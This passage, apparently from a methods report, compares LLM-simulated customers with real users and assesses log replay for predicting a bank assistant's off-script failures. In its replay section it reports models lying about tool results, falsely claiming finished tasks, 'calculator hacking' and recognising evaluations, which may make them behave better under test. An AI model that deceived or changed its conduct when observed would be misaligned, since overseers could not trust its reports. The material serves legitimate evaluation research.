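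The outcome score is 100 × (1 − ECE), where ECE is the expected calibration error. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bands by difficulty and calculated

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

where n_b is the number of tasks in band b, N is the total, and the two p's are the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. The ratings score is 100 × (1 − the average difference between the simulator's ratings and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1).

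| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Outcome | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
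| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31, at 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 scored below Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's models were the exception, rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. The task and measure also matter, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most realistic prompted simulator in Mehri and colleagues' study of WildChat.

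The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%, so Zhou and colleagues call simulated users an "easy mode". It did worse with the four models trained to simulate users or write like people than it did with people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following complicated instructions. An agent's failure with a simulated customer therefore doesn't show that the customer was realistic. An unrealistic customer can still give the right success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the index, yet its calibration error was 0.081, the same as between groups of people.

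The study's biggest limitation for a bank interested in drift is that participants were playing assigned tasks, with no real flight to catch or car to pay for. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, makes this objection to most research on simulator realism, because a participant told to buy a flight never genuinely decides not to. Quality control may also have removed some drift. The researchers kept only conversations in which a model judged that the participant had followed the instructions and stayed in character, so participants who changed the subject might have been excluded. When a researcher checked 51 conversations, the model had rejected 15, including six that the researcher would have kept.

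### RealSim's wider range of conversations

RealSim, by Liu and colleagues, compared seven simulators with about 1,000 real conversations in which users chose their own tasks. The conversations covered 16 domains, from cybersecurity and travel planning to songwriting. One simulator was UserLM-8b, and the other six came from three general models, each run with a generic and a scenario-specific persona. All seven talked to GPT-4o-mini, which had no system prompt.

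The comparison covers eight dimensions: what the user asks for, feedback, emotion, self-disclosure, knowledge of the subject, length, vocabulary and readability, and writing errors. The researchers had removed changes of topic, so the results describe how people and simulators differ while they stay on a task. Many of these dimensions still matter when a customer goes off-script.

### Length and style

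When GPT-4o played τ-bench customers, only 1.0% of its turns were three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Average lengths can be similar despite this difference. In *Lost in Simulation*, which also used GPT-4o to play τ-bench customers, simulated users averaged 13.4 words per turn and the American participants about 12.5. But the simulated users included polite words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of turns, about twice the 19.9% for people.

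The prompted simulators in RealSim wrote far more than real users, even though their instructions described people as lazy typists who split information across messages. Most also made too few errors. A grammar checker found an error rate of 9.17 for real users and 2.06 for GPT-4o-mini with the generic persona.

This probably makes the assistant's job too easy in off-script tests. A real customer might follow "ok thurs" with "and a loan?", and the assistant has to work out whether she wants to borrow money or is asking about a loan she already has. A simulated customer is more likely to thank the assistant and ask whether it could possibly help her apply for a personal loan of around 4,000, which makes the request easy to recognise. The extra thanks may also affect how often drift happens. Assistants tend to answer "thank you" by offering more help, and if the tester has set the simulated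 customer to ask for a loan after such an offer, the thanks would trigger the request.

Asking a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to vary its tone, reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. Turns with a dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

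### How much the user says at once

In one of τ-bench's retail tasks, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for his name and postcode, the human participant playing him typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave both in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the participant in eight.

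Simulated users in RealSim also volunteered more about themselves. They often mentioned relationships, past events and future plans, and scenario-specific personas made this worse.

A bank's simulated customer might give the amount, the purpose and her income as soon as she raises the loan. The tester would then learn little about whether the assistant asks the right questions before sending her elsewhere. Simulated users can also invent background details that create off-script turns nobody planned. If a simulated customer whose card is late adds that her husband is in hospital, a labeller should count that as a personal disclosure, although the tester only wanted to know how the assistant handles late cards. Shorter conversations may lower the drift rate, because they leave fewer chances to change the subject.

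### Reactions to errors and disagreement

When the agent in an airline task found the wrong booking, the human participant answered "No" and repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and asked for help finding the right one, but meanwhile approved extra bags on the wrong booking. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its approach or request in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. These figures are based on phrases such as "instead" and "on second thought" anywhere in the conversation, so they don't show how often a change followed an error.

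A simulated customer who gives way like this could make a poor refusal look adequate. If the assistant misreads her loan request as a question about her card limit, she may accept the new subject, whereas a real customer might repeat the request or leave. Frequent changes of approach can also inflate the drift count if labellers don't check each one against the system prompt.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested reactions to disagreement more directly, using 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. It compared the user's real next message with one a simulator wrote after the same conversation. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

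The simulator seemed to respond more to whether the assistant was right:

| What the assistant did | Judged correct? | Real users who pushed back | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user | Yes | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user | No | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user | Yes | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user | No | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, the user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the edge. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulator, which was supposed to hold the user's view, explained why the argument was wrong.

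These results rely on a language model's judgments of pushback and correctness, and a second model often disagreed with the first about correctness. GPT-6 Luna also responded to 21.2% of challenges by saying that it had meant something else, compared with 5.7% for real users. If all such replies count as pushback, the simulator reacts to challenges about as strongly as people do. The difference between correct and incorrect answers remains whether or not they are counted that way.

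A simulator that has more knowledge than real customers could hide harm caused by a bank's assistant. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a 58-year-old that the bank doesn't lend to anyone over 55. A simulated customer may well object, giving the assistant a chance to correct itself. Many real customers would believe the assistant and give up on the loan. Wrong answers are probably more common off-script, where the operator has given the assistant no instructions or information.

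Huang showed the simulator real users' reactions to similar messages, which brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's but did not make it more sensitive to disagreement. Telling the simulator to use only knowledge the user had shown also helped, mainly because it stopped correcting its own side. However, it still objected to 52.0% of incorrect challenges, compared with 53.7% without the instruction.

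### Feedback

Simulated users in RealSim gave much more positive feedback than real ones. On a measure of feedback that also covers complaints and requests to try again, their distance from real users was 45.4 for GPT-4o-mini with the generic persona, 27.5 for GPT-5.2 and 6.7 for UserLM-8b, where zero is a perfect match. The evidence on complaints is weaker because the labelling model identified only 15 cases of explicit criticism in the 90 conversations the researchers used to check it.

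Models also rate the agent more generously than people do. On τ-bench, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's likeness to a human representative 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option scale, and its overall score for the agent was higher by 18% of the scale. But it was slightly harsher than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

If the assistant answers the widow's message about her husband with a standard line about delivery times, a simulated widow may thank it. A tester who treats her thanks as a sign of quality will count the answer as a success, and asking the same model for a rating could repeat the mistake. Checking the database is no substitute, because people rated as successful 70.6% of the τ-bench conversations that failed the automatic check, and rated as only partly successful or unsuccessful a third of those that passed.

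### What the user asks for

Real and simulated users can break the same task into different requests. In RealSim, real users mostly asked for facts or for the assistant to write something, while simulated users more often asked for advice on how to do the task. For job applications, people asked the assistant to produce or edit a résumé, but users simulated by GPT-4o-mini tended to ask how to improve one.

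A simulated bank customer might ask what to consider before borrowing, while a real customer would ask for a loan. The assistant can answer the first request with general information, but for the second it has to say that it can't arrange loans and tell the customer where to go instead. A test made up mostly of advice questions could miss an assistant that falsely claims to be starting a loan application.

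Simulators also don't change the subject unprompted. In Huang's study, real users changed topic in 6% to 10% of their next messages, and the simulators never did. Of these findings, this is the closest to drift, but WildChat users had no operator's purpose to depart from. Huang also thinks the simulators' prompt probably caused the difference. A bank can't use this result to estimate how often its customers would go off-script.

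Real users' behaviour also varies by domain, and simulators don't always reproduce the differences. Real users expressed more sadness when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, a pattern that UserLM-8b missed. The correlation across domains between real and simulated turn counts was 0.66 for UserLM-8b but 0.18 for GPT-4o-mini with the generic persona. A simulator that behaves realistically with a recipe assistant might still simulate bank customers poorly.

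### When the user stops

RealSim gives limited evidence about when users leave, because it forced simulated users to continue until the fourth turn and stopped them after the tenth. UserLM-8b was the closest to real users on most measures, but it matched their distribution of turns less well than GPT-4o-mini did.

Chen studied customers with something real at stake, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Most of the customers were parents looking for a partner for an adult child, and 793 customers paid. Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to a certain point and compared its next message with the customer's. A language model rated both messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

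Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, while 21.9% of real messages showed the customer considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked the price. On average, simulated messages were too keen by 0.40 points for non-buyers and 0.09 points for buyers. Even among buyers, the share of simulated messages that showed the customer considering a purchase was 12.9 percentage points too high, although Chen concludes that the simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly.

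Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient reduced the bias to 0.10 for non-buyers but made simulated buyers 0.19 points too reluctant. Chen sees this as moving the error from one group to the other. But a perfect simulator could produce the same pattern. Suppose that after identical conversations, half the customers write "busy" and never buy, while the other half ask the price and do buy. The simulator can't know which customer it is playing, so it should write each message half the time. It will then seem too keen compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers.

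Weighting Chen's figures by the real share of buyers in the log (28%) gives an average bias of about 0.31 without the instruction and 0.02 with it. The instruction may therefore have worked better, at least on average, than the paper suggests.

The study compares messages, so it can't measure customers who leave without writing one. Still, it seems fairly clear that simulated customers' tendency to stay affects an off-script test. A real customer who is tired of the conversation may leave before asking about the loan, while a simulated one stays and asks. The simulated customer may also keep talking after an unhelpful refusal, which gives the assistant another chance to help that a real customer wouldn't give it. Telling the simulated customer that it may leave is worthwhile, but the bank should check the result against its own customers' last messages.

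### UserLM-8b's contrasting results

UserLM-8b came closer to real users than any other simulator on most of RealSim's measures, yet scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index. This is partly because it was trained on WildChat, which also supplied some of RealSim's real conversations, so Liu and colleagues expected it to do well on RealSim. RealSim also gave each simulator a short description of a task, much like the intents in UserLM-8b's training. The filter that rejected messages over 25 words prevented the long messages that hurt the prompted models.

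A τ-bench customer has to work from a detailed brief with specific names, order numbers and conditions. UserLM-8b used 4.8 identifiers such as order numbers and email addresses per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. It also expressed certainty in 10.6% of turns, compared with 1.0% for people, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. These mistakes are unsurprising in a small model trained mostly to continue open-ended chats. However, its error reaction score of 80.0 was among the best, so training on real users seems to have taught it something about how people respond when things go wrong.

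The bank's card customer resembles τ-bench's customers more than RealSim's. She needs to give the right date of birth and remember a planned loan request, so a natural writing style isn't enough.

### Dialect, age and country

*Lost in Simulation* is the main source of evidence on whether simulators represent some groups better than others. The researchers recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people. Each participant was given four of 18 τ-bench retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

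| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

With simulated users, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time, close to its result for speakers of Standard American English and well above its result for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The gap between the two groups of speakers remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

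The calibration errors may be overstated because of how the researchers picked tasks. They grouped tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, and took three tasks at each level from none to all five. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵), so some tasks probably landed in the hardest group by chance. This would make simulated users look less accurate for every group of people, but it doesn't explain why the error was larger for AAVE speakers.

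The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. This dialect gap would be easy to miss with the usual measures of style, because the two groups wrote almost the same number of words per turn and were about equally polite.

An assistant that misunderstands some customers' ordinary requests more often will probably misunderstand their off-script ones more often too. Suppose it mishandles 25% of loan requests from a group that makes up a fifth of customers, and 10% from everyone else. The overall failure rate is 13%, but testing with a simulator that writes only like the majority would give 10% and miss the smaller group's worse service.

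Changing the simulator's prompt had mixed effects. Limiting its politeness reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and city raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. Adding a nationality to a persona therefore does not always make the simulated customer a better match.

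There is even less evidence on language. *Lost in Simulation* used only English, 89% of Zhou and colleagues' participants mainly spoke English, and Chen's customers wrote in Chinese to a different kind of assistant. A bank whose customers use several languages would need to compare simulated and real conversations in each language.

### When correct ranking is enough

A developer might reply that none of these differences matter if the simulator picks the right assistant. The bank often just wants to know which of two versions to release. If the simulated failure rate of version A is its real rate, Rₐ, plus a bias, bₐ, and the same holds for version B, then

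simulated difference = (Rₐ − R_b) + (bₐ − b_b)

If the simulation's bias is the same for both versions of an assistant, it cancels, and the simulation gives the right order and the right difference between them. The order can still be right when the biases differ slightly. Snowglobe, for example, ranked Nubank's best version first but greatly understated the improvement. The order reverses when the difference in bias is larger than the real difference and in the opposite direction.

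Unusually clear off-script requests could easily cause such a reversal. In this invented example, version A is good at explicit requests but often misses hints, and 70% of real customers only hint at what they want.

| | Version A fails | Version B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hints, such as "and a loan?" | 30% | 15% |
| Full requests | 2% | 10% |
| Real mix, 70% hints | 21.6% | 13.5% |
| Simulated customers, all full requests | 2% | 10% |

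The bank should release version B, but the simulation favours version A.

Huang's results show why a simulated user should match more than people's overall rate of a behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back far too often, after 50.0% of challenges and 33.0% of endorsements, compared with 21.4% and 9.4% for real users in the same conversations. But the gap between its two rates, 17 points, was fairly close to the 12-point gap for people. GPT-6 Luna's overall rate was more realistic, but it pushed back equally often after challenges and endorsements, so it would be a poor choice for comparing an assistant that contradicts users with one that agrees with them.

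Chen found that the difference between simulated and real customers depended on the sales agent's tactics. After the agent made a pitch, 45.3% of real customers' messages showed them considering a purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated customers' messages. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. If one version of the bank's assistant answers loan enquiries with a sales pitch and another gives the lending team's number, testing them with simulated customers would probably make the first look better than it is.

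Different versions of an assistant also have to be tested with the same simulator for their scores to be comparable. In *Lost in Simulation*, the same agent completed 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Changing the simulator between versions could therefore raise the score by about nine points even if the assistant had not improved.

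Even a uniform bias matters when the bank needs an actual failure rate. If simulation always understates the rate by two percentage points, a version that fails 3% of real customers will pass a 2% limit. Comparisons also stop working when measured rates are near 0% or 100%. Two versions that fail 4% and 2% of real loan requests might both handle every polite, complete simulated request correctly, which would give the bank no basis for choosing between them.

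Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. For off-script behaviour, the smaller set should include real customers' hints and half-finished requests, because simulators leave these out most often.

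## Continuing from real conversations instead of inventing them

A bank that already has a log can use replay instead of inventing a customer who asks for a loan. It takes a conversation in which a real customer asked for one, cuts it off after "while im here can I borrow about 4000 for a car", and has the new version of the assistant write the next reply. Because a real person chose the words and the moment, the bank avoids the long, polite and overly complete requests that simulators tend to write.

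### OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay on ChatGPT with conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. They call the method "deployment simulation", although it has no simulated user. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
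2. Have the new model answer, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the answers automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations and compare.

If X is the new model and Y the old one, the forecast for category c is r_c(X → Y), the rate at which X misbehaves when it answers messages that people sent to Y. The last step is to compare this forecast with r_c(X), the rate at which X misbehaves after its release.

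The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. These included disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and deception, such as lying about what a tool returned or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes.

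None of the categories is about off-script requests, because ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant. But the bank could add its own categories, such as "claims to have started a loan application", and replay only the off-script turns in its log.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first checked whether replay predicted which misbehaviours would become more or less common with each new model. They compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 92% of cases (12 of 13) and the existing tests did in 54% (7 of 13).

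Half of the difficult prompts' misses were for extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to them, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, replay scores 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 of 10. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. Replay still looks better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

Most forecasts of the rates were within a factor of 2 to 5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times. The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it were searching. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

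A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Over all 20 categories, replay was no more accurate on average than this forecast. The table gives the number of GPT-5.4 categories in which replay came closer to the real rate than each alternative.

| Change in the real rate | Closer than difficult prompts | Closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
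| Less than 1.5 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |

Replay did best where rates changed most, but an operator doesn't learn which rates changed until after release. Replay can also reveal failures that nobody had thought to measure. In retrospect, the automated search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

Most of the large errors came from an imperfect copy of the live product. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. This should have reproduced its real rates but didn't. They mainly suspect the software that generated the answers, which differed from ChatGPT's. With a perfect copy, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

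The bank would also have to imitate its look-up tools. By the time it replays the late-card conversation, the card has probably arrived, so a live look-up would return the wrong answer. A new assistant with live access might also order a real replacement. In a separate test with coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools. At first, a judging model mistook the imitation for real tools only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original conversation, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only access to live services. The bank could start by returning the logged delivery result whenever the new assistant makes the same look-up.

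### Whether the model recognises a test

An assistant that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers. To measure this risk, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 whole conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of conventional evaluations. Its reasoning suggested it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

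A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, so the researchers also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 produced while answering for explicit mentions of an evaluation. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in evaluations designed to provoke scheming or cheating, compared with 0.018% in real use. Such thoughts also seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in those evaluations than in replay.

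The study's conventional evaluations included no chats with simulated customers, so it doesn't show how easily an assistant would recognise one. But simulated users leave clues, and even ConvApparel's simple word-based classifier could usually identify them. An assistant that notices such clues might take unusual care with the widow's message or a loan request, and the bank would underestimate the assistant's failures with real customers.

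The bank can check for this by mixing real and simulated transcripts and asking a model which are tests. If the model labels 5% of the real ones and 60% of the simulated ones as tests, the assistant may be able to tell them apart too. That would be a good reason to compare the assistant's answers to similar requests in replay and simulation, though it wouldn't prove that the assistant behaves differently.

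### What replay leaves out

Replay requires logs and permission to reuse them. Some operators may not be allowed to reuse customers' conversations at all. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, which operators use to build their own assistants, so the study doesn't test replay on a deployment like the bank's.

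Public conversations can partly replace private logs for general-purpose assistants. Williams and colleagues also replayed WildChat, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But WildChat's conversations are general-purpose, so they can't supply off-script turns for the bank.

Invented conversations can sometimes produce nearly the same ranking of models as real ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies by replaying conversations from WildChat, then compared the order with results from Petri, a tool that invents conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both rankings, 53 of 55 pairs were in the same order. They suspect that both rankings may mostly reflect common failures, such as invented facts, in which case the agreement wouldn't extend to rarer failures.

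Replay can't reliably measure rare failures either. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. The bank has far fewer off-script turns, so it can only measure failures that are much more common. If the new assistant correctly answers all 40 requests for other bank services in the invented log, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. Replay also misses anything that never reached the log, such as disclosures that a privacy filter rejected.

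The earlier replies in a replayed conversation come from the old assistant. If the new version would have said goodbye where the old one offered more help, the customer might never have asked for the loan. Replay therefore tests how the new assistant handles drift that has already happened, but not how much drift it will cause. It also stops after one answer, before the customer can accept a refusal, repeat her request or go back to asking about Thursday.

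In preliminary experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This is plausible for the rates they were measuring, because their graders judged only the last answer and the sampled messages already came from different stages of real conversations. The result may not hold for drift that develops over several turns, because the assistant's earlier answers can affect its later ones.

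Suppose a new assistant wrongly gives loan advice 5% of the time if it refused the previous loan question, but 60% of the time if it answered that question with advice. A customer asked about loans in three consecutive messages, and the old assistant refused each time. In replay, the new assistant always sees the old refusals, so its failure rate is 5% at each message. In live use, the rate would be 5% at the first message, 7.8% at the second and 9.3% at the third.

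### Adding a simulated user to a real opening

A simulated customer could take over where the log stops being useful. The bank replays the conversation up to the loan request and lets the new assistant answer. The simulator then reads the whole conversation and writes the customer's next message. The drift up to the loan request is still real, and only her reaction to the new answer is invented. Her earlier messages also show the simulator how she writes.

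The description of the customer's goal and persona should use only the part of her logged conversation before the cut. Using the rest would bring back the look-ahead bias described in *Controllable User Simulation*. The description can include the old assistant's replies up to the cut, because they are part of the conversation the simulated customer is continuing.

The bank could also cut the conversation one message earlier, just before she asks for the loan. The new assistant would write the reply that might prompt the request, and the simulator would generate her next message, which may or may not include it. This could help estimate how much drift the new version causes. But it relies on the simulator to change the subject at a realistic rate, which prompted simulators rarely do.

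*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the combination. Its 1,000 cases were built from the logs of a widely used Chinese assistant, and 63.2% of them included earlier turns. Seven assistants answered each case, and a simulated user continued the conversation. A model trained on real users' preferences compared the assistants' single answers and, separately, their whole conversations.

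The same two assistants came top both times, but Claude Opus 4.8 rose from fifth place to third and Hunyuan-3 fell from third to fifth. Further turns can therefore change how assistants rank. Hong and colleagues did not have real users continue the conversations with the seven assistants, so we can't tell which ranking is more accurate.

The researchers also found that assistants that routinely ended their answers with an offer to continue tended to have more conversations end early, with a correlation of 0.83. They caution that this may reflect the simulator's own rules for stopping. If real bank customers respond to such an offer by asking for loans but simulated ones leave, the simulation will contain too little drift.

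In a separate test, Hong and colleagues had simulators take over 150 real sessions at an early, middle or late point, and compared the results with what the users had done. Showing the simulator real messages from similar situations brought its wording closer to the real user's for 11 of 12 models. But on each of three measures of feedback, such as whether the user disliked an answer, it helped only three of the ten models with complete results. So a simulated customer could write like the real one but react differently to a refusal.

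The 1,000 cases also differ from ordinary use because they all came from sessions with negative feedback, and a language model rewrote the users' messages to protect their privacy. The rewriting probably removed some of the hints and half-finished sentences that make real openings valuable. The bank would do better to replace only names, numbers and other identifying details.

One real opening can also have several continuations. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with openings from prepared tasks, and in five of its six subject areas each simulated user continues from the same opening question and the same first reply from the assistant under test. The bank could likewise have one simulated customer accept the new assistant's refusal, another repeat the request and a third ask about Thursday's delivery.

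Ten continuations of one conversation provide less information than ten different customers. For n openings with m continuations each, the effective sample size is

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of continuations that share an opening. With the 60 drifting conversations from the invented log, ten continuations of each and a ρ of 0.5, the bank would have 600 conversations but only as much information as from about 109 independent ones.

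Before relying on the combination, the bank should test the simulator on the old assistant's real replies to off-script turns, because the bank knows what those customers did next. Wang and colleagues evaluate simulators similarly, having them write messages at several points in the same real conversation without passing those messages to the assistant. The bank would compare how often real and simulated customers accept a refusal, repeat the request, return to their card enquiry or leave.

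None of these studies checks whether the combination predicts real failure rates better than replay alone. The bank could test this by adapting OpenAI's final step. Before releasing a new version, it would record separate forecasts from replay, simulation and the combination. It would then label a sample of the new version's off-script turns and see which forecast was closest to the observed failure rate.

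### Three operators

The best method depends on what the operator already has and what it plans to change.

| Operator | Replay | Fully simulated conversations | Real opening, then a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Not possible without logs | The main option, but can't establish real rates | Possible after a small pilot |
| With a month of logs | Tests the first answer to real off-script turns | Adds kinds that are rare or missing | Tests what happens after that answer |
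| Changing models | Compares both models on the same messages | Tests conversations where earlier replies would change a lot | Looks for failures that build up over several turns |

Before launch, a bank can use simulated customers to find off-script requests that its assistant handles badly. It can't tell how often real customers will make those requests, so it should report a failure rate for each kind and wait for logs before estimating an overall rate. Even a small pilot can supply some real openings for the simulated customers to continue. At the invented log's 6% drift rate, 200 pilot conversations would include about 12 that drift, which is enough for this purpose but too few to measure a failure rate.

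An operator with a month of logs should start with replay. At the invented rates, an assistant with 100,000 conversations a month would have about 6,000 that drift, including 500 unrelated requests. One with 2,000 conversations would have only about ten unrelated requests, too few to test that category properly without simulated customers. Both should use recent logs, because Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. If the operator changes how the assistant opens conversations, the old openings may no longer fit, and the operator will need to simulate some conversations from the start.

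Changing models while keeping the same system prompt is closest to what Williams and colleagues studied. The bank should run the replay with the old model as well as the new one. If the old model fails on 10% of logged loan requests but only 6% in replay, the replay setup is too easy, and the new model's failure rate in replay is probably too low as well.

Replaying both models on the same messages also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 500 loan requests, both models fail on 30, only the old one fails on another 30, and only the new one fails on another 15. The failure rates are 12% and 9%. The standard error of the 3-point difference is

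√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where b and c are the numbers of requests that only the old or only the new model fails, and n is the total. This gives 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 if each model had answered a separate set of 500 requests. The bank could then continue a sample of the new model's conversations with simulated customers, including some where its first answer was correct, since a customer who asks again may still get loan advice.
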